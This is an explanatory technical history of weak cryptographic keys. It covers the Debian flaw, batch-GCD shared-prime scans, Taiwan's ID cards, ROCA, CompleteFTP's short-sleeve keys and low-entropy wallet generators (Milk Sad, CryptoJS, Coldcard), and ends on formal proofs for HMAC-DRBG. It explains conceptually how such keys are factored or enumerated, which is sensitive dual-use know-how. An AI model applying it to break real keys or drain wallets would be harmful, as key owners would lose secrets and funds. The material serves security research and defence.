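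Yilek and colleagues checked more than 50,000 web servers every day for almost six months, beginning four days after the Debian flaw was announced. They found weak keys on 751 servers, about 1.5% of those that responded. At the end of the period, 30% of the 751 still had them. Earlier studies of other serious flaws had found that owners fixed half the affected systems within about 10 to 20 days. Some certificate authorities also failed to check for weak keys, and in 16 cases an authority renewed a certificate for the same weak key.

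Lenski (2025), in *Surveying public keys used on the Internet*, found these keys still in use in 2024 on 12 SSH servers and 14 web or other TLS servers. Two of the SSH servers each had a pair of weak keys from consecutive process IDs.

### Why a shared prime breaks two keys

A Debian key is easy to recognise because the cause is known and the list of possible keys is complete. The researchers who ran the 2012 scans found weak keys without knowing what had produced them. They used a property of RSA, the most common type of public key at the time.

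An RSA public key contains a large number called the modulus, which is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. In 2012, the longest modulus anyone had publicly factored had 768 bits, and factoring it had taken a team several years. Most keys had 1,024 bits or more.

Finding a factor that two numbers have in common is much easier than factoring either of them. Take 187 and 253 as two very small moduli. Euclid's algorithm, which is more than two thousand years old, repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder:

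- 253 divided by 187 leaves 66
- 187 divided by 66 leaves 55
- 66 divided by 55 leaves 11
- 55 divided by 11 leaves 0

The last nonzero remainder, 11, is the greatest common divisor (GCD). Dividing 187 and 253 by 11 gives their other prime factors, 17 and 23, which breaks both keys. A computer can find the GCD of two 1,024-bit moduli in about 15 millionths of a second. If the moduli have no prime in common, the GCD is 1 and this method breaks neither key.

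The method cannot factor two identical keys because their greatest common divisor is the modulus itself, as Pelofske (2024) notes in *An Efficient All-to-All GCD Algorithm for Low Entropy RSA Key Factorization*. Identical keys are still dangerous, since each owner holds the other's private key.

Nobody knows beforehand which keys share a prime, so a scan has to compare all of them. Eleven million moduli form about 6 × 10^13 pairs, which would take 30 years to compare at 15 millionths of a second each. A batch method by Daniel Bernstein instead compares each modulus with the product of all the others in one step. Suppose the collection also contains 247, which is 13 × 19. To check 187, the method multiplies the other two moduli, 253 and 247, to get 62,491. Dividing that by 187 leaves a remainder of 33, and the GCD of 33 and 187 is 11, the shared prime. The same procedure for 247 leaves 134,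 whose GCD with 247 is 1, so 247 shares no prime with the others.

For millions of moduli, the full product is about two gigabytes, and computing it separately for each key would be far too slow. The batch program multiplies the moduli in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, until a single product remains. It then works back through the same stages, taking remainders, until it has one for each modulus. It divides by the square of the modulus so that it can remove that modulus from the product at the end. Most of the calculations are shared between neighbouring keys, and 11 million moduli need only 24 stages. Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012), in *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, did the whole comparison in 1.3 hours on rented computers for about $5. Pelofske's newer variant ran about six times faster than this method in tests on up to 120,000 keys.

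### The two surveys of 2012

Two teams announced in February 2012 that they had independently broken thousands of RSA keys in this way. Lenstra, Hughes and colleagues gathered 11.7 million keys for *Public Keys* (2012), mainly from an archive of web certificates and from users of PGP, an e-mail encryption system. The keys contained 6.4 million different RSA moduli. Very few had a flaw that showed when they were checked one at a time, but comparing them with each other revealed that 12,934, or 0.2%, shared primes and could therefore be factored.

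Almost all the broken moduli had 1,024 bits. Nobody had publicly factored a properly made modulus of that length, and Lenstra and colleagues said doing so would be historic. "Factoring 12720 such moduli is a statistic," they added. They noted that an earlier analysis had found standard RSA keys as unpredictable as they should be, but that this held only for each key in isolation.

Heninger and colleagues collected their own data by contacting every public address in IPv4, the internet's main addressing system. They retrieved keys from 12.8 million TLS servers and 10.2 million SSH servers. Combining these keys with the certificate archive gave them 11.2 million moduli, and they factored 16,717 of them. The factored keys were used by 64,081 TLS servers (0.5% of the total) and 2,459 SSH servers.

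They also looked for whole keys that repeated, but these were harder to interpret. About 61% of TLS servers had the same key as another server, often for a harmless reason such as one company running many machines. That 61% includes servers using a key the manufacturer had built into every unit of a product, which made up roughly 5% of all TLS servers. Only 0.34% of all TLS servers seemed to have generated the same key as another device by chance. A 2011 survey had also found repeated keys but dismissed them as "curious, but not very frequent". Shared primes are clearer evidence of a fault, because no owner has a reason to reuse half a key. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had compiled the certificate archive, said the search for shared primes had found subtler faults than a search for shared keys could.

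Lenstra and colleagues could not explain the patterns they found. The most puzzling was a group of 36 moduli made up of every possible product of two different primes from a set of nine. They thought it had to come from very poor seeding or deliberate wrongdoing. Heninger and colleagues found the same pattern in IBM servers' remote-management cards, which could generate only those nine primes. A later study attributed this limit to a bug in the code that generated the primes.

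### Devices that made keys too early

Nearly all the weak keys that Heninger and colleagues could trace came from routers, firewalls and other devices without a screen or keyboard. The manufacturers were responsible for the fault, not the owners. Products from 41 companies accounted for 99% of the servers with factored keys. The largest group was Juniper's SRX security devices, and the researchers broke 27% of the SRX keys they saw. The SRX flaw was unrelated to Dual EC or the altered ScreenOS code.

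Such a device often generates its keys automatically the first time someone switches it on. An ordinary PC gathers entropy from keystrokes, disk timings and its clock, and saves some for the next start. A new router may have no keyboard, disk, working clock or saved entropy.

Linux offered programs two sources of random numbers. /dev/random made a program wait until the system had collected enough entropy, while /dev/urandom returned numbers immediately, even if the system had collected none. The Linux documentation advised against using /dev/urandom for long-lived keys, but all the open-source programs that Heninger and colleagues examined used it by default, in part because /dev/random could leave a program hanging. On one typical server, Linux took 66 seconds after start-up to feed its first collected entropy into /dev/urandom, and the SSH server program had read its seed well before then.

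To imitate a small device, the researchers turned off the sources of entropy it would lack and started a PC 1,000 times. Each time, they read 32 bytes when the SSH server would normally start. With proper seeding, 32 bytes should never repeat. The 1,000 starts produced 27 different values, and the most common one came up 23.7% of the time.

This explains identical keys, but not keys with only one prime in common. To explain those, Heninger and colleagues looked at OpenSSL, which mixes the current time in whole seconds into its pool whenever it draws a random number. Two routers that start in the same state find the same first prime. If the clock moves to the next second while they are searching for the second prime, small differences in speed can lead them to different primes. The researchers tested this by generating 14 million keys under controlled conditions, and shared primes appeared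 at the starting times they expected. Without the clock, the devices would have made identical keys, whose factors a GCD cannot reveal, so the added randomness made the keys easier for outsiders to break.

No one component was plainly at fault. Linux supplied numbers as documented, OpenSSL turned them into valid keys, and the manufacturers assumed that both would work as they did on a PC. *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices* (Hastings, Fried and Heninger, 2016) notes that standard unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately, are poor at detecting this kind of failure. The Linux developers added protections in July 2012. In 2014 they added a function that makes programs wait only until the system has a proper seed.

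Poor seeding did even more damage to another type of key, DSA. Every DSA signature needs a fresh random number, and reusing one for a different message exposes the private key. Heninger and colleagues recovered the DSA keys of about 1% of all SSH servers, compared with 0.03% for RSA keys with shared primes. This evidence counts strongly against an early version of the paper by Lenstra and colleagues, which had concluded that RSA was "significantly riskier" than DSA. That team had not collected signatures from servers, so it could not detect the repeated random numbers.

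### What repeats reveal

How many keys does a scan need? Suppose a generator has N equally likely seeds and the scan includes k keys from it, each made from an independent seed. Two given keys match with probability 1/N, and there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The chance of no match at all is close to e^(−k²/2N), which falls to one half when

k = √(2 ln 2 × N) ≈ 1.18 √N.

| Possible seeds | Keys for an even chance of a repeat |
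|---|---|
| 2^15 (Debian, on one type of computer) | About 213 |
| 2^32 | About 77,000 |
| 2^39 | About 870,000 |
| 2^64 | About 5 billion |
| 2^128 | About 2 × 10^19 |

Population scans are so effective because the number of keys needed to find a repeat grows only with the square root of the number of possible seeds. The 2^39 row has about 550 billion seeds, yet a repeat will probably appear among fewer than a million keys. Lenstra and colleagues guessed that some of the devices in their collection had about 32 bits of entropy, which is low enough for a survey of millions of keys to find repeats. If some seeds are more likely than others, as in the experiment with 27 values, repeats appear even sooner.

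The number of repeats also indicates how bad the fault is. If k devices draw from N possible seeds, a scan should find about k²/2N matching pairs, so 50 pairs among 10,000 devices suggest around a million possible seeds, or 20 bits. The same reasoning applies to shared primes, with N as the number of possible starting states for the first prime.

But k counts only keys from the same faulty generator, not all the keys in the survey. If a scan includes 10,000 devices of one model, an even chance of a repeat requires a seed of 26 bits or less. With a 40-bit seed, the scan would almost certainly find no repeats, even though an attacker with enough computers could try every seed. Heninger and colleagues warn that devices with accurate clocks may also produce keys that all differ but depend only on the time of the first start and the device's configuration.

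A scan for repeats can't detect Dual EC. When properly seeded, Dual EC has so many possible states that finding a repeat would take on the order of 10^38 keys, and someone with the trapdoor doesn't need repeats. Such a scan also misses keys that are all different but follow a recognisable pattern, as in the ROCA flaw disclosed in 2017.

Repeated keys are also hard to detect in software with few users. If a coding agent writes a program for one company that makes only 50 keys in its lifetime, even a 15-bit seed would produce a repeat less than 4% of the time. The developers could generate thousands of keys themselves and compare them, as Heninger and colleagues advise device makers to do with finished products, but the test has to imitate real use. Keys from many freshly started copies of one Debian machine would soon have repeated, but a long run of keys on a single machine would have hidden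 the flaw.

### Later surveys

Other researchers have repeated the search for shared primes with larger or newer collections of keys. Hastings and colleagues pooled scans from 2010 to 2016. Kilgallin and Vasko's *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era* (2019) used their company's scans from 2015 to 2019 and a sample from public certificate logs. Allshouse's *The Impact of Flawed Pseudorandom Number Generators in Network Devices* reports a three-month scan by the security-ratings company Bitsight and yearly samples up to 2021. Lenski's survey for the company SandboxAQ used keys gathered in 2024.

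| Survey | Different RSA moduli | Broken through shared primes |
|---|---|---|
| Lenstra and colleagues | 6.4 million | 12,934 (0.20%) |
| Heninger and colleagues | 11.2 million | 16,717 (0.15%) |
| Hastings and colleagues | 81.2 million | 313,330 (0.39%) |
| Kilgallin and Vasko, internet scans | 57.6 million | 249,548 (0.43%) |
| Kilgallin and Vasko, certificate logs | 100 million | 5 |
| Allshouse | About 86 million | 13,652 (0.016%) |
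| Lenski | About 11.5 million | None, apart from Debian keys |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because a key is more likely to have a match in a larger collection, and because the 2016 and 2019 surveys include devices that had gone offline years earlier.

The rise up to 2016 was real, though. After the 2012 study, its researchers warned 37 manufacturers about weak RSA keys. About half acknowledged the message, and five published a security advisory. Hastings and colleagues found that the number of vulnerable devices on the internet kept growing and that owners hardly ever fixed them. Among the Juniper devices they tracked, about 1,100 addresses switched from a weak key to a sound one, and 1,200 switched the other way. The biggest fall came in April 2014, when nearly 30,000 Juniper devices disappeared from the scans after the announcement of Heartbleed, an unrelated flaw in OpenSSL.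 Their owners had probably disconnected them or blocked outside access. New products also appeared with the old fault, including some from Huawei in 2015.

Kilgallin and Vasko broke 1 in 172 certificates from the internet scans, but only 5 in 100 million from Certificate Transparency logs. These logs, which date from 2013, are public records of the certificates that widely trusted authorities issue, mostly for websites. A router usually signs its own certificate, so no authority sees it and it doesn't appear in the logs. Website operators also tend to make their keys on ordinary computers that have been running for a while and have plenty of entropy.

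Lenski also found no weak keys in recent logs and partly credits the logs themselves, because they put pressure on authorities to examine what they sign. That pressure may have helped with short keys and known Debian keys, but it can't be the main reason shared primes are so rare there. Before the logs existed, Heninger and colleagues had already found only two factorable certificates among nearly two million that browsers trusted. Anyone who judged the world's key generators by the logs alone would have missed almost the entire problem.

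Allshouse's figures suggest that shared primes became much rarer among devices. In random samples of 10 million keys from each year, the number of keys with shared primes fell from over 20,000 in 2015 to about 1,200 in 2021. Most of the remaining keys belonged to old models that earlier studies had identified, and many had expired certificates. Lenski's count of zero fits this trend but is weaker evidence than it seems. More than half of the 20 million keys in that survey came from certificate logs, and another quarter came from users of code-hosting sites such as GitHub. Only about 3.3 million came from servers, and a small sample is less likely to contain two keys that share a prime.

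Internet scans also miss devices behind a firewall, but a manufacturer can check those devices' keys from its own records. Chi, Enright and McGrew of the network-equipment maker Cisco did this in *Detecting Weak Keys in Manufacturing Certificates* (2023), which studied about 226 million device certificates from a single manufacturer over 12 years. They found signs of poor entropy in the keys of millions of devices, including products that no earlier study had implicated, and their work led to the discovery of three new vulnerabilities.

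## 2013–2026: Keys with a recognisable pattern or too few possible seeds

A search for shared primes can break a key only if another key contains the same prime. In 2012 a team that had run such a search on keys from Taiwan's identity cards noticed that the shared primes looked unusual. By working out what had gone wrong inside the cards, the team also broke keys that shared no prime with any other key. Later scans looked for unusual-looking keys from the start.

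### Taiwan's identity cards

Taiwanese citizens can use a smart card to file taxes or update a car registration online. The card generates its own RSA keys, and a government authority signs the public keys and puts them in an online directory. For *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* (2013), Bernstein, Chang and colleagues downloaded about three million certificates from this directory in March 2012. They checked the keys for shared primes, which took 45 minutes on a desktop processor, and broke 103 of them.

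One prime appeared in 46 of the broken keys. In binary, it is two ones followed by almost all zeros. The card's random number generator had evidently supplied 512 zeros. The card then set the first two bits to 1, a common way to ensure a prime has its full length, and moved up to the next prime number. Seven keys shared another prime, which came from repeating the bits 001.

The team guessed that the generator sometimes got stuck repeating a pattern of one, three, five or seven bits. That fault could produce only 164 different primes, so they tried dividing every modulus in the collection by each one. This broke 18 more keys, and trying nine-bit patterns broke another four. Some other primes followed a pattern except for one or two stretches of wrong bits. For these the team used Coppersmith's method, which can find a prime from a close approximation. In total, the team broke 184 keys, 81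 of which shared no prime with any other key.

The Taiwanese authority learned of the first 103 keys in April 2012. It revoked only those certificates and replaced only those owners' cards. Bernstein and colleagues argue that this was the wrong response, because a repeated prime shows that the generator is broken and makes every key from the same hardware suspect. The 81 further keys support their argument. After seeing the longer list in June 2013, the authority began tracing the rest of the faulty batch through 408 registration offices.

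A lack of repeated primes would not have shown that the cards were secure either. Bernstein and colleagues point out that if each card had put its serial number at the start of its primes, no two cards would have shared a prime. Anyone who understood the fault could still have guessed the primes easily.

### What the cards' certificates covered

Both the chip and the finished card had security certificates. *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, the research team's SmartFacts website, says that the German BSI had certified the Renesas chip at level EAL4+ of Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. The card, from Chunghwa Telecom, had an American and Canadian certificate for Level 2 of FIPS 140-2, a standard for cryptographic equipment.

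SmartFacts found no evidence that either certification had assessed the quality of the generator's design. The evaluators apparently tested the output of a few chips in a limited range of conditions, but the fault was intermittent. The FIPS certificate was valid only for cards running in "FIPS mode", in which the software checked for generator failures and processed the random bits before using them. The same card could run without these protections, and the authority estimates that it issued about 10,000 cards that way through human error.

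Even the continuous test that FIPS 140-2 required would have missed some of the bad keys. The test could be as simple as comparing each 16-bit block of random bits with the previous one and raising an alarm if they match. This catches a generator stuck at zero but misses one that keeps repeating 001. Because 16 is not a multiple of three, each block starts at a different point in the pattern from the block before it, so the two never match.

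### Identifying the software behind a key

Setting the first two bits of a prime leaves a recognisable pattern in the key even when the generator works properly. Each prime is then at least three quarters of the largest number of its length, so their product is at least nine sixteenths of the largest possible modulus. Software that chooses primes differently can produce smaller moduli. A single modulus below that limit shows that the key didn't come from a program that sets both bits.

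In *The Million-Key Question*, Švenda, Nemec and colleagues (2016) used traces like this to identify the source of RSA keys. The team, from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, had set out to learn how smart cards generate these keys, and analysed more than 60 million new key pairs from known sources. Their conference slides list seven programming choices that affect public keys. The security blog Light Blue Touchpaper explains that programs differ slightly in how they eliminate unsuitable numbers and where they set their cut-offs when searching for primes. These differences are often enough to tell from the public key alone which library or card probably made it.

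The researchers also classified over ten million keys from web and other TLS servers to estimate which libraries people were using. This kind of classification can quickly find keys from a library with a known flaw. It can also help identify people who want to stay anonymous, such as the operators of hidden websites.

A recognisable pattern in a key isn't necessarily a weakness. Requiring a prime to start with the bits 11 rules out about half the candidates, which removes one bit of unpredictability out of roughly a thousand. A pattern is a weakness if it leaves too few possible primes or gives an attacker a shortcut. Keys from chips made by Infineon, a large German manufacturer, had a pattern that gave attackers a shortcut.

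### ROCA

By the end of January 2017, several of the same researchers, with colleagues in Cambridge and Venice, had found out how to break Infineon keys. They told the company within days and made the flaw public that October in *Public disclosure*, published by CRoCS, the Brno university's security laboratory. The flaw became known as ROCA, short for "The Return of Coppersmith's Attack", the title of the paper that Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) presented a few weeks later (*ROCA*).

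Infineon's software library built its primes with a formula that restricts the remainders they leave when divided by small numbers, and the restriction carries over to the public modulus. Dividing an affected modulus by 11 always leaves 1 or 10, out of ten remainders possible for a sound modulus. Dividing it by 37 always leaves 1, 10 or 26, out of 36 possibilities. About one sound key in 60 would meet both conditions by chance. Repeating the check with a few dozen small primes practically eliminates false alarms.

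This check needs only one public key and takes a fraction of a second. But a standard statistical suite doesn't include it, and nobody had reason to try those divisions before studying keys from these chips. The keys contained two primes of the right length and did not repeat, so they also passed functional tests and searches for shared primes.

CRoCS estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost no more than $76 and a 2,048-bit key about $40,000, at 2017 prices for rented computers. The researchers had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number could be 100 or even 1,000 times higher. They found such keys in electronic identity documents, login tokens, software signing and the chips that protect computers during start-up. Owners could use the quick check to find out whether to replace their keys, but attackers could also use it to choose which keys were worth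 paying to break.

The affected devices held FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria EAL5+ certificates, the latter a level above the Taiwanese chip's. Certification again missed a fault, but of a different kind. In Taiwan, some cards had received bad random bits. Infineon's generator was sound, but the library discarded much of the unpredictability when it turned random bits into primes. Every RSA key the library made was therefore vulnerable, and better tests of the generator would not have revealed the flaw.

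An evaluator could have caught the flaw by working out how many different primes the formula could produce, or by generating many keys and comparing their primes with freely chosen ones. The researchers took the second approach, without reverse engineering the chip or its library. The chips had been in use since at least 2012. *Analysis and use of RSA keypair generation bias* (Sýs, 2020), a talk to certificate authorities and browser makers, contrasts the wide use of such chips with the industry's secrecy. Because of that secrecy, few outsiders could review the formula itself.

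### Short-sleeve keys

In June 2026 researchers announced another group of keys with a visible pattern. Hanno Böck runs badkeys, a free service that checks public keys for known flaws. He had collected a very large number of keys from certificate logs, internet scans and PGP users, and he searched them for RSA moduli with unexpectedly many zeros. *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials*, by Trail of Bits, the security company that worked with Böck, describes two patterns in the results. In both, blocks of zeros recur at regular intervals between stretches of ordinary-looking data.

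One pattern came from CompleteFTP, a file-transfer program. Computers store very long numbers as a row of smaller ones, and CompleteFTP used 32-bit slots for these. Its key-generation code requested only one random byte (8 bits) per slot from the operating system and copied each byte into its own slot, leaving the other 24 bits at zero. The researchers called the keys "short-sleeve" because the random bits did not cover the full length of each slot.

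Some of the zeros remain when the program multiplies two such primes to make the public key. In decimal, for example, 1,003 × 2,001 = 2,007,003. The nonzero digits are too small and too far apart to carry into the gaps. The flaw is therefore visible in the public key. It also makes the key breakable, because multiplying without carries works like multiplying polynomials, and polynomials are much easier to factor than large integers.

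A 1,024-bit prime from this code still contained roughly 250 random bits, far too many for anyone to guess. Two users would essentially never get the same prime, so a search for repeats would have found nothing, however many keys it covered. The keys were easy to factor because of the form their primes took, not because they lacked entropy.

Trail of Bits recovered 603 RSA and 74 DSA private keys from CompleteFTP. Its researchers first tested a recent version of the program and got sound keys, because the faulty function was still in the code but nothing called it any longer. The developers had stopped using it for RSA in March 2019 and for DSA in December 2023, when they switched to standard library functions. In old scans, the number of servers with weak keys rose from December 2016, when the flaw first appeared, and stopped rising when the new RSA code came out. Many customers have since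 updated the program but kept their old keys, so in May 2026 the maker released a version that checks for them and warns the user.

The other pattern, found in 26 broken RSA keys, remains unexplained. The keys include some from expired Yahoo and Verizon certificates and some from NetApp devices. The researchers asked the companies which product had made the keys, but got no answer. The certificates were in public logs, where earlier surveys had found hardly any shared primes, but a search for shared primes does not detect this kind of flaw.

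### Why a weak recovery phrase looks valid

Most of the recent cases of generators with too few possible seeds involve cryptocurrency wallets. A wallet computes its secret keys from a single random number, usually 128 or 256 bits long. It converts this number into a recovery phrase of 12 or 24 words from a fixed list of 2,048, so that owners can keep a copy on paper. Anyone who has the phrase can spend the wallet's money.

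Each word represents 11 bits, so 12 words hold 132 bits. Of these, 128 are the random number and the other four are a checksum, which the wallet computes from the number to catch copying mistakes. When somebody enters a phrase, the software checks that all the words are on the list and that the checksum is right. About 15 in 16 wrongly copied phrases fail.

Every 128-bit number has a correct checksum, including all zeros. If a weak generator supplies a number of the right length, the wallet adds the matching checksum and the resulting phrase is valid. The checksum detects only errors made after the wallet chose the number, so it can't reveal that the generator had too few numbers to choose from.

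An outsider who knows the generator can list those numbers and work out the wallet addresses each one leads to. Bitcoin and most similar currencies record every payment in a public ledger called a blockchain, so the outsider can look up which addresses hold money. This works even if there is only one weak wallet, because it doesn't require any two wallets to be the same.

### Milk Sad

In July 2023 thieves emptied a large number of wallets at once, and a group of friends with backgrounds in software and security traced the thefts to Libbitcoin Explorer, a command-line Bitcoin program. According to *CVE-2023-39910* (2023), the entry on the flaw from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, the program's command for making a seed had at most 32 bits of entropy regardless of settings. A user who asked for 256 bits received 256, but the result was always one of about 4.3 billion possibilities.

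The command used the Mersenne Twister, a generator designed for simulations, and seeded it with a 32-bit number. If the seed is zero, the 24-word phrase begins "milk sad", which gave the flaw and the research group their name. The program's developers replied that their documentation had advised against using the command this way. INCIBE notes that others disagree. Blockworks' *Researchers flag security concern for users of certain crypto wallets* quotes a warning to people who had followed an appendix to *Mastering Bitcoin*, a standard textbook.

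Thieves may have learned from a similar flaw that a research team at the wallet maker Ledger had disclosed earlier in 2023. Milk Sad (2024) identifies that flaw as one in a version of Trust Wallet that also used the Mersenne Twister. An older Trust Wallet flaw, from 2018, came to light after further thefts. *Trust Wallet's Fomo3D Summer* (2024) reports that the security company SECBIT began investigating because victims were reporting losses, some from wallets they said had never been online. The 2018 version had seeded its generator with the time, which left fewer than 31 bits of entropy.

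Researchers later linked the Milk Sad type of weakness to LuBian, a Chinese bitcoin-mining pool. Its wallets had lost more than 120,000 bitcoins in December 2020, over two and a half years before the Milk Sad flaw became public.

Finding all the weak wallets took much longer than finding the flaw. In 2023 the group identified 2,630 wallets that a single owner seemed to have created automatically in 2018. Milk Sad's *Update #13* (2025) reports that there were at least 227,294. The group had assumed that the software restarted the generator for every key, as Libbitcoin Explorer does. From another researcher's hint, they learned that this owner's software had often made 18 or more keys in a row from one start, so most of the keys came from further along in the generator's output. By the time the group looked there, somebody had taken the remaining money, mostly between December 2023 and January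 2025. The report's author suspects thieves who had worked out the same thing earlier, but the owner has never come forward to confirm this.

### CryptoJS

On 27 May 2026 somebody took about $3.1 million from 431 wallets within hours. The security company Coinspect noticed hundreds of unrelated wallets sending their balances to the same few addresses. According to The Hacker News, Coinspect went through every phrase the suspected generator could produce, computed the matching addresses and checked them against public ledgers. By 30 June it had a list of 2,114 exposed addresses. With 2^39 possible seeds, a search for repeats among these addresses would have had at most about a 1 in 250,000 chance of finding one.

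Coinspect announced the flaw in July under the name Ill Bloom, and in August identified the source as CryptoJS, a widely used JavaScript cryptography library. The Hacker News reports that the faulty function was 12 years old and that Coinspect had confirmed five wallet apps that used it. Thieves had taken at least about $5.7 million in two sweeps since late May.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-71851 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the weakness arose because the function seeded a simple generator from JavaScript's ordinary random function, which is not meant for secrets. A request for 128 bits produced one of about 2^39 possible results, and a request for 256 bits produced one of about 2^47. Doubling the length of the secret therefore made it only about 256 times harder to guess, instead of 2^128 times.

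Version 4.0.0 of CryptoJS had already replaced the generator, which protected new phrases in apps that adopted it but not existing ones. To find out which apps had used the old code, Coinspect followed payments between wallets, searched public code and took apart Android apps and browser extensions. It could not examine apps that had disappeared from the stores, so other apps may be affected.

Coinspect could compute the secret keys of exposed wallets, but it did not think this gave it the right to move the money. On 10 June it noticed that the May thief had missed about $2.1 million belonging to one victim. It tried to reach the owner through currency exchanges, but the warning came too late.

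### Coldcard

The largest of the 2026 thefts involved Coldcard, a small device that keeps a wallet's keys offline and is typically bought by people who don't trust ordinary computers. On 30 July some owners discovered that their bitcoins had disappeared the day before. By mid-August the analysis firm Galaxy had traced about 1,779 stolen bitcoins from more than 8,600 addresses, according to The Block's *Coldcard exploiter moves 45% of funds stolen from 'Wave 3' attacks* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the loss at $100 million or more.

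The device has a hardware random number generator, and its firmware contained working code to use it. In March 2021 the maker, Coinkite, reorganised the software that creates wallets. Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026) explains that a programmer had set an option to zero to switch off a software generator that came with MicroPython, the programming language the firmware used, but zero switched it on. A safety check should have stopped the build, but it tested only whether the option had a value, so zero passed. After the reorganisation, new wallets got their numbers from the software generator, which started from the chip's identity number and some timers.

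Block's *Predictable RNG Fallback and 32-Bit Reseed in COLDCARD Firmware*, an analysis by the payments company's engineers, shows why later checks did not catch the numbers. One check rejected two identical numbers in a row, which even a poor generator rarely produces. Another required more than four different values among 32 bytes. The firmware then hashed the result, which made it look uniformly random but left the number of possibilities unchanged. As with Juniper's second generator, reviewers had confirmed that the good code was present, but not that the program ran it.

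Coinkite estimates that the older Mk2 and Mk3 models had about 40 bits of entropy. For newer models, which add randomness from other chips, it estimates 72 bits. Block is less optimistic about the newer models, because the firmware kept only 32 bits of the added randomness and the rest of the estimate depends on timer values that an attacker may be able to narrow down.

The following times assume a million guesses per second. An attacker with a thousand times the computing power would need a thousandth of the time.

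| Source of the phrase | Possible phrases | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Libbitcoin Explorer, any length | 2^32 | 72 minutes |
| CryptoJS, 128 bits requested | About 2^39 | 6 days |
| Coldcard Mk2 and Mk3 | About 2^40 | 13 days |
| CryptoJS, 256 bits requested | About 2^47 | 4.5 years |
| A sound 12-word phrase | 2^128 | About 10^25 years |

Coldcard's code was open to public inspection for the five years the flaw existed. Coinkite says it had one of the best available AI models review the code for security problems a few weeks before the thefts, and that the model found nothing serious. The company assumes the thieves used AI to find the flaw. The law firm Irwin Mitchell, which has published advice for victims, says there doesn't appear to be any evidence of how they found it.

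AI did help once people knew something was wrong. Bitcoin Optech (2026), a technical newsletter, reports that several developers immediately reproduced the attack with the help of leading models. They had a much easier task than Coinkite's reviewer, since the thefts had already pointed to the way the device created wallets. One failed review, with an unnamed model and unknown instructions, is weak evidence about what AI review can do, but it does show that a clean report from a good model does not rule out a flaw of this kind.

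Coinkite's repair added a check that stops the build if wallet creation would use the wrong generator. The check addresses the cause directly and needs no sample of output.

### When a scan can work

To find weak keys, outsiders need to see something that depends on them. Taiwan's directory and the Bitcoin ledger made this easy. Ulrich explains in *Far From Random* that a preview version of Proton Wallet had made account recovery phrases with only 32 bits of entropy. Outsiders could not scan for these phrases because they could not tell which accounts had one. The security company Zellic found the flaw in 2024 by reading the code, and Proton cancelled the weak phrases.

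The number of samples a scan needs depends on what the people running it already know. Researchers had broken 103 of more than two million keys from the Taiwanese cards before anyone understood the fault. Once the team had a model of the fault, they could test each further key by itself. In the wallet cases, someone who had identified the generator needed only one address to test a guess.

Knowing what to look for has usually been the hardest part. CompleteFTP's faulty keys had been visible to internet scans since 2016, but researchers noticed them only after Böck searched for excess zeros. Most of the Milk Sad group's 227,294 wallets had been visible in the ledger since 2018. An instruction to look for anything unusual would not have helped much in either case, because a number can be unusual in endless ways.

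Thieves found the weaknesses in Libbitcoin Explorer, CryptoJS and Coldcard before researchers did. They had a strong financial motive and could see on the ledger which wallets were worth attacking. Researchers had found ROCA and the Proton flaw without a theft to alert them. As far as anyone knows, they also found Randstorm, a weakness in browser-based wallets from 2011 to 2015, before thieves did. Unciphered's *Randstorm* describes how the company came across it in January 2022 while helping a customer locked out of a wallet.

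Scans therefore work best for finding flaws in widely shared software with public output. They work poorly on a one-off program from a coding agent, and the program's mistake may not resemble any that researchers have seen. Passwords made up by language models are easier to study because anyone can ask a popular model for thousands of them and look for patterns.

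## 2014–2026: Proofs that code meets its specification

A scan has almost nothing to compare when a program makes only a few keys. A formal proof starts from the program's code, so it doesn't need any keys. Someone writes a specification, which states precisely what the program should do, and then proves that the code does this on every input. A computer checks each step of the proof.

### What a proof covers and what it assumes

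The insecure generator described earlier replaces a 512-bit number x with the last 512 bits of 2x² + 3x + 1. Its last bit alternates between 0 and 1. Tests could confirm this for a few billion of the 2^512 possible values of x, but a short proof covers them all. Since 2x² is always even, the result is odd exactly when 3x + 1 is odd, which happens exactly when x is even. The last bit therefore changes at every step.

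Proofs about real programs need thousands of steps like this, and people make mistakes checking them. Researchers therefore write the proofs in a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if it can confirm every step. Examples include Coq (since renamed Rocq), F* and Lean.

Formal proofs are especially good at exposing errors that tests tend to miss, such as arithmetic that goes wrong for one input in billions. But they assume that the specification describes what people want and that the proof assistant does not accept false proofs. They also assume that the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, preserves the code's meaning, and that the processor carries out those instructions as documented. A random number generator also needs an unpredictable seed, which depends on things outside the code.

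### The 2017 proof for HMAC-DRBG

HMAC-DRBG is one of the random number generators that NIST kept in its standard after removing Dual EC. The open-source encryption library mbedTLS implements it in C. In *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG*, Ye, Green and colleagues (2017) proved in Coq that this code follows the standard and that most of the standard's algorithm is secure. This was the first machine-checked proof to cover both the code's correctness and the algorithm's security for a random number generator in real use.

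The generator uses HMAC, which applies a hash function (here SHA-256) to turn a secret key and a message into a short scrambled block. The generator's state is a key k and a block v. To produce output, it replaces v with HMAC(k, v) as often as needed and outputs each new v. It then uses HMAC to compute a new k and v for the next request.

For the correctness proof, the team wrote NIST's standard as a mathematical function in Coq and showed that the C code computes the same function. To check that they had read the standard correctly, they ran the Coq function on 240 of NIST's known-answer tests. The function passed them all in half an hour, though it was about a million times slower than the C code.

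The security proof uses the standard definition, in which a procedure D tries to tell the generator's output from random bits. The proof compares a series of generators, starting with the real one. The second answers the first request with truly random bits, the third does so for the first two requests, and so on until every answer is random. If D can barely tell each generator from the next, it can't do much better at telling the real generator from the fully random one.

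D has two ways to tell neighbours apart. It could exploit a weakness in HMAC, or it could get lucky and see HMAC receive the same input twice within a request, in which case the output repeats too. For a request of b blocks of η bits each, the chance of such a repeat is at most (1 + b)²/2^η. After q requests, the difference between D's two probabilities is at most

q × (ε + (1 + b)²/2^η),

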